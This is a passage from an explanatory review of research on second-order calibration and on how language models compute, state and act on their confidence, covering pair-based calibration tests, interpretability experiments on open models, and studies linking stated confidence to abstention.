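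For a calibrated predictor, the total uncertainty m(1 − m) is the average of f(1 − f), which is the randomness in the outcomes, plus σ², which is the predictor's ignorance. The total is 0.25 for both fair coins and trick coins, but it comes entirely from randomness for the fair coins and entirely from ignorance for the trick coins. The ignorance depends on the predictor, because someone who could inspect the trick coins would sort them into two groups, each with a variance of 0.

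*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker condition called epistemic calibration, which requires only that outcomes match the mean of each distribution the predictor gives. A variance of 0 for the trick coins would satisfy it, so it doesn't test whether the variance is right.

### Why pairs of outcomes are needed

Nobody observes f directly. If we toss each coin once, about half the tosses in each group land heads, so we can't tell the groups apart however many coins we toss.

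*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model predicts a 50% chance that a bone will need a cast. The X-rays that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart. One doctor's opinion per X-ray isn't enough to distinguish the two situations. If a second doctor judges each X-ray independently, the two doctors will disagree half the time in the first situation and never in the second.

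If an input has probability f of a positive outcome, two independent outcomes for that input are both positive with probability f². The share of pairs with two positive outcomes therefore estimates the average of f², which the second condition requires.

Johnson and colleagues proved that predicting pairs with ordinary calibration is equivalent to second-order calibration. Developers can therefore use standard training methods, with pairs of answers as targets instead of single answers. The title of *Experts Don't Cheat* refers to the idea that looking at a neighbour's paper only helps a student who doesn't already know the answer. If the model gives an answer with probability p, and with probability p′ after seeing an expert give the same answer, the variance is p(p′ − p). Seeing one toss of a fair coin leaves the forecast at 0.5, so the variance is 0. For a trick coin, one toss raises the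 forecast from 0.5 to 1, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A small variance also limits how far the forecast can be from the truth. If a calibrated predictor gives a group of coins a mean of 0.5 and a variance of at most 0.002, at least 95% of the coins have a true probability within √(0.002/0.05) = 0.2 of 0.5.

The mean and variance don't fully determine the distribution of f. Suppose f is 0.3 for half the inputs in a group and 0.7 for the other half. The mean is 0.5 and the variance 0.04, but both would be the same if f were 0.5 for 84% of the inputs, 0 for 8% and 1 for 8%. Sets of four outcomes can distinguish these groups, but pairs can't. Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor higher-order calibrated if it gets the whole distribution of f right, and they prove that predictors can approach this by using larger sets of outcomes.

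### Experiments with repeated labels

Both research groups used CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. They used the share of people who chose a label as f. Johnson and colleagues compared each method's variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities. Their best pair-trained model had a second-order calibration error of 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the best existing method, an ensemble of eight networks.

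A harder version of the task added classes and scrambled the centre of each picture. The pair-trained model's error was 0.011, while the ensemble's rose to 0.134. The ensemble's average variance stayed at 0.014 even though its actual squared error nearly tripled. Agreement between networks was a poor sign of knowledge here, because the networks could all fail to learn the same thing.

Ahdritz and colleagues started from an ordinary image classifier and corrected it with sets of labels. Its estimates of how much people disagreed about the images improved as the sets grew, with a significant gain from using more than two labels per set. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty were mainly unusual ones that people still found easy to identify, such as objects seen from odd angles.

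In a text-based test closer to ordinary language model use, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on randomly chosen true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Any one statement has a low probability even when the model knows the digit, because many other statements are also true. They therefore divided p by p′. For a known digit, this ratio is close to 1 however unusual the wording, so it avoids a weakness of log-probability confidence. For the 2,506th digit, which the model hadn't learned, the ratio was 0.53 for a statement that the digit is even and 0.29 for a statement that it is six.

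In theory, the fraction of a calibrated model's statements that are false is at most 1 minus this ratio, and the measured rates were generally slightly below that limit. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it occasionally reached 10,000 or more when the sampled text was malformed. Calibration is much harder to achieve over pairs of whole sentences than over ten image labels.

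### How much data estimation takes

Ciosek and colleagues worked out how many pairs it takes to estimate a predictor's second-order calibration error. With n pairs, their estimate is off by about 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so making the estimate twice as accurate takes roughly four times as many pairs. They also proved that no method can improve on 1/√n in the worst case.

The result applies to predictors whose mean and variance have a little random noise added. Adding noise, or an alternative such as sorting the outputs into bins, is necessary because a predictor that outputs exact decimals may never give two inputs the same pair of numbers, which leaves no group to average over.

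The same data can correct inaccurate variance estimates. In one simulation, the variances from an ensemble of 20 deliberately undertrained networks correlated at only 0.10 with the true ones. A correction fitted to 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

Another simulation shows why the size of the variances matters as well as their ranking. A clinic had to decide which borderline patients to refer to specialists. The uncorrected variances ranked the patients correctly but were too small, so a rule that referred only patients whose expected benefit exceeded a threshold left out the whole group that would have benefited.

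### Forecasting a model's own success

Suppose a model assigns a P(IK) of 0.6 to each of 100 questions, and 60% of its sampled answers are right. The forecasts are calibrated, but the success rate could vary across questions in many ways. The table shows three, with the results we would expect from sampling two answers per question. The final column gives the accuracy of a majority vote among 11 samples, assuming that all wrong answers to a question are the same.

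| Success rates on the 100 questions | Both right | One right | Both wrong | σ² | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 36 | 48 | 16 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 45 | 30 | 25 | 0.09 | 54% |
| 1 on 60 questions, 0 on 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.24 | 60% |

If every question has a success rate of 0.6, the model's errors are random slips and voting removes many of them, but voting changes nothing if the model always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong. In the middle row, voting does harm because the model already fails often on the hard questions, and voting makes it fail on them almost every time. Similarly, if a program can check the answers, three attempts would solve 94% of the questions in the top row but still only 60% in the bottom row.

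A developer can also use the variance to see whether a better predictor of success is possible. In the top row, no predictor can do better than assigning 0.6 to every question. In the bottom row, a better predictor could assign 60 of the questions a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0.

One pair of answers per question is enough to separate the extremes. With 100 questions, the "both right" count typically varies by about five through chance, so 36 is easy to distinguish from 60 but not from 45. Kadavath and colleagues graded 30 answers per question to train P(IK), far more than this test needs.

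The two attempts have to come from separate conversations, since a model that can see its first answer may repeat it. They also have to use the same sampling settings, because the chosen temperature partly determines how much a model's success varies between attempts. At a temperature close to 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so almost every success rate is close to 0 or 1 and the top row can't occur.

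### Why the repeated outcomes must be attempts

Two reliable experts asked who directed *Fight Club* will both say "Fincher". The claim that he directed it is either true or false, so f is 1 or 0 and f² equals f. A calibrated variance must then be m(1 − m), which is 0.24 for any group of such claims held at 60%. Because the variance follows from m, it adds no information. Ahdritz and colleagues note a similar limit in medicine, where each patient's health outcome happens only once.

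Second-order calibration adds most to the self-prediction reading, specifically to forecasts like P(IK) that cover answers the model has not yet given. For a stance on a single fact, pairs of labels test nothing beyond what single labels test.

A commitment can still be more or less definite. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) represents a model's uncertainty as a set of probabilities and decides whether the model should answer using a rule called interval dominance. Under this rule, a model that gives Fincher 0.5 to 0.9 and every other director at most 0.4 would answer "Fincher", because its lowest probability for him is above its highest for anyone else. If it gave him 0.3 to 0.9 and Sofia Coppola 0.1 to 0.6, it would abstain because the ranges overlap. An agent that maximizes its expected score needs only a single probability, so the interval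 affects what it commits to only if it follows a more cautious rule.

### Two other things called second-order

A model may also make a claim about its own calibration curve, such as "when I say 60%, I am right 60% of the time." This is a probability about a probability, but it describes the average success rate in a group, while σ² describes the spread. The claim is true in all three rows of the table, and single graded answers are enough to test it. Suppose the model instead claims that when it says 60%, it is right 50% of the time. On the self-prediction reading, this replaces one forecast with a better one, while on the commitment reading it gives the model a reason to change its stance, and Roush's rule supplies the new number.

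Psychologists call a person's answers "type 1" and their judgments about those answers "type 2". Type-2 sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. AUROC measures it, but *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) points out that AUROC also depends on how well the person does the original task, because someone with clearer evidence about which answer is correct also has more information for judging how confident to be.

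The M-ratio compares the information in a subject's confidence ratings with the information behind its choices. In a two-choice task, d′ is the distance between the two kinds of stimulus as the subject perceives them, in standard deviations. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′/d′, and it equals 1 if the ratings use all the information behind the choices. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information beyond what drove the choice.

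Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, including judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so stated confidence captured only part of the available information. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks, rising and falling with d′, but the M-ratio did not. Differences in AUROC between tasks can therefore reflect how easy the tasks are rather than how much of the available information a model's confidence captures, which is a reason for caution about such comparisons in earlier sections.

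The M-ratio suits two-choice tasks best. For open-ended questions, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measures what share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness goes away once the confidence is known. The forecaster from the first section reports 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and is right 70% of the time overall. Knowing her confidence removes about 17% of the uncertainty about whether she is right.

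Type-2 sensitivity measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and high sensitivity supports the self-prediction reading. A high M-ratio also fits the commitment reading, since a stance and the confidence in it should rest on the same evidence. But type-2 sensitivity can't replace pairs, because a model that says 60% every time has an AUROC of 0.5 in all three rows of the table.

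### Tests on verbalized confidence

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) appear to have come closest to testing second-order calibration on verbalized confidence, in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. They asked models for the lowest and highest defensible probability for each answer, and treated a wide interval as a sign of ignorance.

In one experiment, GPT-5-mini's intervals behaved as a measure of ignorance should. The model had to infer a letter-shifting rule from examples in which some letters randomly appeared in lower case. More of this randomness lowered its ordinary stated confidence but hardly changed its intervals. With more examples, the intervals narrowed as the model's errors fell, while its ordinary confidence did not improve.

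On three sets of unambiguous questions, probability intervals separated Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers from its wrong ones better than a single stated confidence did, raising AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05. The difference was small for GPT-5. The models also tended to choose the answer whose interval had the highest lower bound, which suggests some connection between the intervals and what the models commit to.

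Yang and colleagues' main results rely on AUROC and rank correlations, which would stay the same if a model halved the width of every interval. So the results don't establish that the intervals are the right width, and the clinic simulation showed how much errors in width can matter.

Johnson and colleagues' proof suggests a test that doesn't require a model to state a variance. An evaluator could ask the model for the probability that it will answer a question correctly and the probability that it will do so in both of two separate attempts. A reply of "60% and 36%" would predict random errors, while "60% and 60%" would predict questions that the model either always or never gets right. Grading two fresh attempts at each question would test both numbers.

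## Experiments on how networks compute the stated number

A model that writes "90%" might have assessed its answer immediately after writing it, or it might have produced a number only when the prompt asked for one. Researchers can't tell which happened by grading answers, but with open models they can examine the network itself.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Since a probe can find information in the activations that the network doesn't use, researchers also intervene. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations to see whether the output changes. In patching, they run the network on damaged text, but replace the activations at one token and one layer with those from a run on the undamaged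 text. If the original behaviour returns, those activations carried enough information to produce it.

### Computed on request or stored in advance

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, compared two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, a model works out its confidence only when asked for it. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model automatically assesses every answer, stores the result and retrieves it if asked.

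The order of the prompt makes the two possibilities testable. Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, read a trivia question, its earlier answer, and a line break. The prompt then instructed it to rate the answer, without reasoning, in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", where the model gave its rating. The model's activations at the line break can't reflect the request, which comes later in the text. If changing those activations changes the rating, the network had already stored something relevant to confidence.

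For the steering experiment, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for 25 answers to which Gemma had assigned very low confidence from those for 25 to which it had assigned very high confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not have come from a difference between right and wrong answers. Adding the direction at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered the confidence, with the strongest effects at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break.

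In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages taken from other answers, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the line break's activations at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activations recovered none. A partial recovery is expected, because the replaced tokens still affected every other position. A noising experiment left the text intact and replaced the line break's activations with an average, which partly disrupted the ratings.

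The line break carried confidence that could transfer to an unrelated question, rather than only the content of the answer, from which later layers would have to work out a rating. The researchers tested this by copying the line break's activations from one question to another of similar length. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the opposite swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between two equally confident answers had much less effect.

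The last experiment traced how confidence information reaches the stated number by blocking attention between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of trials. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than in a control condition. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer had its effect in earlier layers. Confidence seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon. In the longer prompt, blocking the direct link made no difference, probably because the information passed through the instructions instead. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the main route but not necessarily the only one.

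### What the model stores

The stored signal contains more than the probabilities of the answer's words. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the last token before the answer, where the network produces the answer's first word, had no effect on the rating. A P(IK) predictor makes its prediction from roughly this position, so the rating does not seem to be a forecast computed before the answer and then carried forward.

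These experiments make it unlikely that Gemma invents the number when asked. They don't settle whether the number is a commitment or a self-prediction, since an assessment of how well "Fincher" answers the question could support either. Gemma's answer was also in the prompt, so the same process might assess anyone's answer. In that respect the rating resembles P(True). Evidence about what the signal predicts best is more informative. Kumaran found that post-answer activations in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 track later commitment more closely than correctness, and that steering them changes whether Gemma 4 abstains.

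### Noticing a mistake after making it

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about human confidence. A typical task in Fleming and Daw (2017), *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, is to judge whether something on a screen is moving left or right. On a first-order account, one internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence. If the signal favours "right", a person answers "right", and their confidence depends on how strongly the signal favours it. Their confidence can't fall below 50%, because a signal favouring "left" would have made them answer "left". They can therefore be unsure, but they can't conclude that they have just made a mistake.

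On a second-order account, a person's confidence draws on evidence that is partly separate from the evidence behind her choice. Fleming and Daw describe this as equivalent to judging someone else's performance. Suppose she is correct 80% of the time and has just answered "right". Her record gives odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is correct. If independent evidence now favours "left" by 9 to 1, the combined odds that she is correct are 4 to 9, so her confidence should be about 31% and she can tell that she has probably made an error. If the new evidence favoured neither side, her confidence would be 80%, the same as her success rate.

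Second-order confidence therefore combines the two kinds of evidence that distinguish the readings of a stated number. Her record supports a self-prediction, while the new evidence about the movement supports a stance. A system within a network could use both without representing them separately, and an experimenter could not then classify its output as either a self-prediction or a stance.

Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate case, in which evidence of the same kind keeps arriving after the choice. This too lets a person notice errors, so error detection requires something to be added after the choice, but not necessarily a separate evaluator.

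On a first-order account, a language model's stated confidence comes from the token probabilities that produced its answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* by having Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, state its confidence, and then judge whether each answer was correct. Token probabilities predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which errors Gemma would catch (0.737), while token probabilities did not (0.481). A probe of the activations at the line break did better still (0.958). When the researchers damaged the answer's tokens, Gemma lost almost all of its ability to detect errors, and restoring the line break's activations recovered about 74% of that ability.

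The paper's theoretical argument, that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors, is weaker for trivia than for a choice between left and right. The most probable of many possible answers may have only a 30% chance of being correct, so a first-order system could sensibly judge it wrong. The stronger evidence is that Gemma's token probabilities did not predict which errors it caught.

Gemma's error detection was also limited. It endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The line break held some information that its stated confidence lacked, including a weak signal of which wrong answers it would correct on a second attempt (AUROC 0.614). Its stated confidence and token probabilities predicted these corrections no better than chance.

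### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how a model's information about its accuracy relates to the confidence it states. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they used one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem over 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked fairly well, but they relied on almost perpendicular directions in the activations. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

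Two directions picked at random in the Qwen model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine near zero is less striking than it sounds. When Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions for each property, the sets were also about as far apart as random ones. This suggests that the two directions are unrelated, not that training has pushed them apart. Activations along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, because both may rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones.

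The prompt also matters because it asked the model how confident it was that it could solve a problem, without letting it solve the problem first. The stated number was therefore a verbal P(IK), whereas Gemma rated a finished answer. The two sets of results are compatible, since a model could assess its answers in some detail and still be poor at predicting its success beforehand. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that Gemma's error-detection direction was almost perpendicular to its P(IK) direction, with a cosine of 0.007.

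A third prompt asked for a confidence rating and a solution together. The directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned (up to 0.26) when the model only rated its confidence, but opposed (as low as −0.63) with this prompt. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". The name may be misleading, because they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning, and the prompt asked for the rating first. The reversal seems to come from asking the model to do both tasks.

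They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each problem and steered the stated confidence towards it. On competition mathematics, this cut Llama's calibration error from 14.9 points to 3.7, and Mistral's from 35.1 to 3.3. The researchers steered the model only in a separate run in which it stated its confidence without solving the problem. Much like the evaluator who relabels every "90" as "70", they improved the forecast without changing the model's answers.

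Other studies have found the same loss of information between activations and stated confidence. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, while the best probe on its activations reached 0.837. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes on a forecasting model recovered a well-calibrated probability, which the model's stated forecast distorted. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected that a model was working from corrupted input, but its stated confidence reflected little more than whether the output looked plausible.

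A researcher trains a probe on hundreds or thousands of graded answers that the model has no access to, so the link between certain activations and success may come from the probe rather than the model. In that case, the model contains the information needed to estimate how likely it is to be right but doesn't compute the estimate, so it isn't failing to report one.

A probe may also pick up something superficial, such as the wording of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a Qwen model's sampled answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes usually became informative within the first few layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth. The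 probes generally improved in later layers, so this is mainly a problem for claims that a network assesses itself in its first few layers.

### Circuits that inflate confidence

A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that produces some behaviour. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for circuits that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. They used 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama, which answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the true one and kept the cases where high confidence fell sharply. They then traced which connections accounted for the fall.

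Fewer than 1% of the connections reproduced most of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the network's preference for high numbers over low ones. The most important components were in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from a control experiment on this circuit in Qwen that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true". Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with "politician", which is true, "priest", which is plausible but false, or "board game", which makes no sense. Across many such questions, the network's preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 points on their scale for the true answer, 7.7 for the plausible false one and 8.7 for the senseless one.

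A sincere but mistaken stance would produce a similar pattern. Someone who is 90% sure that Feilden was an architect can give at most 10% each to "politician" and "priest", regardless of which answer is true. A forecast based only on how often the model gets such questions right would hardly change if a different answer were presented as the model's own. The control therefore fits the commitment reading slightly better, although nothing about Feilden supported such high confidence in "architect".

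This evidence is narrow, however, because the researchers had selected cases in which the true answer lowered the model's confidence. When they analysed cases in which the true answer raised Qwen's confidence, even though Qwen had failed to give it, they found a different circuit that shared none of its ten most important components with the first.

Steering the ten main components improved calibration considerably, reducing Llama's expected calibration error from 0.570 to 0.020 on one set of factual questions. A standard statistical correction fitted to graded answers did slightly better, at 0.008, without changing the network. The intervention is therefore more useful as evidence that these components influence the stated number than as a way to correct it.

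### Reasoning and larger models

Nearly all these experiments used open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and most used questions with short factual answers. Outsiders can't repeat them on the leading closed models, because the methods require access to activations. In the main experiments on cached retrieval, Gemma was also told not to reason before giving its rating, while current models often reason at length.

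Kumaran and colleagues tested one reasoning model, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small. Patching and swapping activations at the line break after its answer again changed its stated confidence. But replacing them with an average had no effect, apparently because the reasoning contained the same information. Probes predicted the stated confidence increasingly well as the reasoning went on, and best at the final token of the reasoning. In such a model, the line break seems to be one of several places that hold the assessment. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering also changed the confidence that a larger model, Olmo 3 32B, stated on competition mathematics.

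*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that a model's forecast of an event was largely fixed before the model began to reason. For some tasks, then, the reasoning that a user reads may contribute little to the final number.

If a model stores a single assessment of each answer, it should also rank the answers similarly however a researcher asks for its confidence. Gemma's ratings of the same answers in two runs correlated at 0.63. In the smaller Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with confidence in five verbal categories. Most of the numbers were 90 or above, so they barely separated the answers. Even if these models store an assessment of each answer, much of it never reaches the user.

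## Tests of whether models stand behind the confidence they state

If a model's stated confidence is a commitment, the model should be more likely to submit an answer it marked "90%" than one it marked "60%". Researchers can test this by recording the model's confidence in an answer and later letting it withhold that answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase test of this kind on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

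### Answering or abstaining

In Phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded its log-probability confidence, which they calibrated on a separate set of questions. In another run, they showed the model its answer and had it rate its confidence on the ten-class scale from the previous section. In Phase 2, they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned the model in the prompt that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

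GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in Phase 1. Its token probabilities from Phase 1 were a much better predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia. An extra 10 points of confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely.

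Nobody told the models how confident they had to be to answer, but their choices imply a threshold, the confidence at which a model abstains half the time. Qwen's was 67.5%, which would suit a game where a wrong answer loses about twice as many points as a right one gains. GPT-4o's reported threshold was about 77%, although the published coefficients for a fit on confidence alone imply about 56%. Both models shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as their confidence rose, so neither followed a strict cutoff.

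Phase 3 tested whether confidence causes abstention. The researchers computed a confidence direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, much as in the previous section's steering experiment, then steered Gemma along it on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

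This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the answer. The researchers picked the 50 examples by how far Gemma's probability for its best answer exceeded its probability for abstaining, so the direction already included a tendency to abstain. They also estimate that 67% of the steering effect passed through changes in confidence, but this estimate has the same weakness because their measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining.

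In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, such as 60%, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for help. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but GPT-4o was far too cautious. When its token probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Qwen followed the instruction more closely, reaching the same abstention rate at a threshold of 67%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers had tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept one that worked.

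The table compares the models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. A pseudo-R² measures the fit to abstention in Phase 2, and it is 0 for a prediction that uses only the overall abstention rate. All the fits also include question difficulty, wording and ease of retrieval.

| Model | AUROC for correctness, stated | AUROC for correctness, token | Fit to abstention, stated | Fit to abstention, token | Fit to abstention, both |
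|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.175 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. But it predicted abstention about as well as token probabilities did, and combining the two improved the fit for every model. Stated confidence was therefore related to the models' later choices beyond what token probabilities or whether their answers were correct could explain.

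The researchers also used a probe to predict, from Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1, whether the answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.59. After they controlled for both confidence measures, its output did not predict when Gemma would abstain (0.51). So Gemma's abstentions don't seem to have come from a hidden internal signal that its answers were wrong.

### The decision–truth gap

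The models in Phase 2 chose among the options afresh, so abstaining didn't quite show whether they stood by their earlier answers. Kumaran removed this complication in the June 2026 paper discussed in the first section. A model answers a question and, in a separate run, rates its answer, with no hint that it will have to decide anything. Later it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to commit, in which case a fictitious user will see the answer, or abstain, in which case the user gets "I don't know".

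Kumaran then calculates two AUROCs for each confidence measure, one for how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones and one for how well it separates answers the model commits to from those it withholds. The decision–truth gap is the decision AUROC minus the correctness AUROC. The table gives both AUROCs for the four non-reasoning models on short factual questions, using the ten-class scale for stated confidence.

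| Model | Stated, correctness | Stated, decision | Token, correctness | Token, decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in all four models, while token probabilities showed no consistent gap between the two. The pattern was similar on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions with ten options. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt wording and rating scale, including the reasoning models, the average gap for stated confidence was +0.16. For token probabilities, the average gap across 23 combinations was indistinguishable from zero. Many of the 46 combinations share a model or a question set, so they are far from independent.

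GPT-4o's token probabilities predicted its decisions considerably better than its ten-class confidence ratings did. The gap between how well a measure predicts decisions and how well it predicts correctness was smaller for token probabilities only because they also predicted correctness better. A large gap therefore doesn't mean that stated confidence is the best guide to what a model will do.

A gap is also compatible with the number being an honest estimate of correctness. The forecaster from the first section reports 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and is calibrated at both levels. If she submits all her 90% answers and withholds the rest, her confidence predicts her decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74. Her gap is +0.26, the same as Gemma 4's. Applying a cutoff to any graded estimate can produce a gap like this, because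 the decision then depends only on the estimate, while correctness also depends on luck.

### What is left after removing token probabilities

To try to solve this problem, Kumaran fits a straight line for each model that predicts stated confidence from token probability. The residual is the part of stated confidence that the line doesn't explain. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should be noise and predict nothing. If stated confidence also contains a readiness to commit, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness.

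For the ten-class ratings, the residual left after removing token probabilities from stated confidence predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set. Its median AUROC was 0.64 for the decision and 0.49, or chance, for correctness. In the reverse analysis, the residual left after removing stated confidence from token probabilities still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Results varied considerably between models. On the factual questions, Gemma 4's ratings kept about 90% of their above-chance power to predict decisions after the subtraction, while GPT-4o's kept 17%.

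However, this argument depends on where the noise enters. If a model has a good estimate of correctness and adds noise only when writing the number, the noise won't affect the later decision, and Kumaran's reasoning holds. But the estimate itself may be noisy. For example, a model might treat an obscure name as familiar for no good reason. This could raise both its rating of the answer and its chance of submitting it, without making the answer more likely to be right. The residual would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found.

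The analysis shows that the rating and the decision share a factor that token probabilities don't capture and that is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. It doesn't settle whether this factor is a readiness to commit or a mistaken opinion about the answer. If stated confidence is a commitment, the second possibility is just as interesting, because people also act on mistaken views they sincerely hold.

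Kumaran also puts some weight on the finding that, in several combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, meaning that higher residuals went with more wrong answers. Some of this reversal may be an artefact of the subtraction. When Gemma 4 rated its MMLU-Pro answers from 0 to 100, 98.6% of its valid ratings were 100. Subtracting a multiple of the token probability from nearly constant ratings gives a residual that ranks answers in roughly the reverse order of token probability. The residual's AUROC for correctness was therefore 0.215, close to one minus the token probability's 0.80. Kumaran sets this case aside as degenerate, but the same problem could occur in a milder form when ratings are less tightly clustered. The artefact can't explain why residuals predicted decisions, because it would push the AUROC for decisions below 0.5 as well.

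The method also assumes that token probabilities capture nearly all of a model's evidence about correctness. If they miss some, the residual contains evidence that is sensible for the model to act on. The assumption is reasonable for the non-reasoning models, whose stated confidence added very little information about correctness beyond what token probabilities provided.

### Reasoning models

The gap also appeared in four models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. Kumaran tested each on four sets of questions, including *Humanity's Last Exam*. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

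Token probabilities are a much poorer stand-in for evidence here. By the time a model has finished reasoning, it has usually settled on an answer and gives it a probability close to 1, however uncertain it was earlier. Kumaran therefore interrupted the reasoning at 95% completion on two of the question sets and read the probabilities there. Qwen's token probabilities still had an AUROC for correctness of only 0.54 to 0.56 across three question sets. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them.

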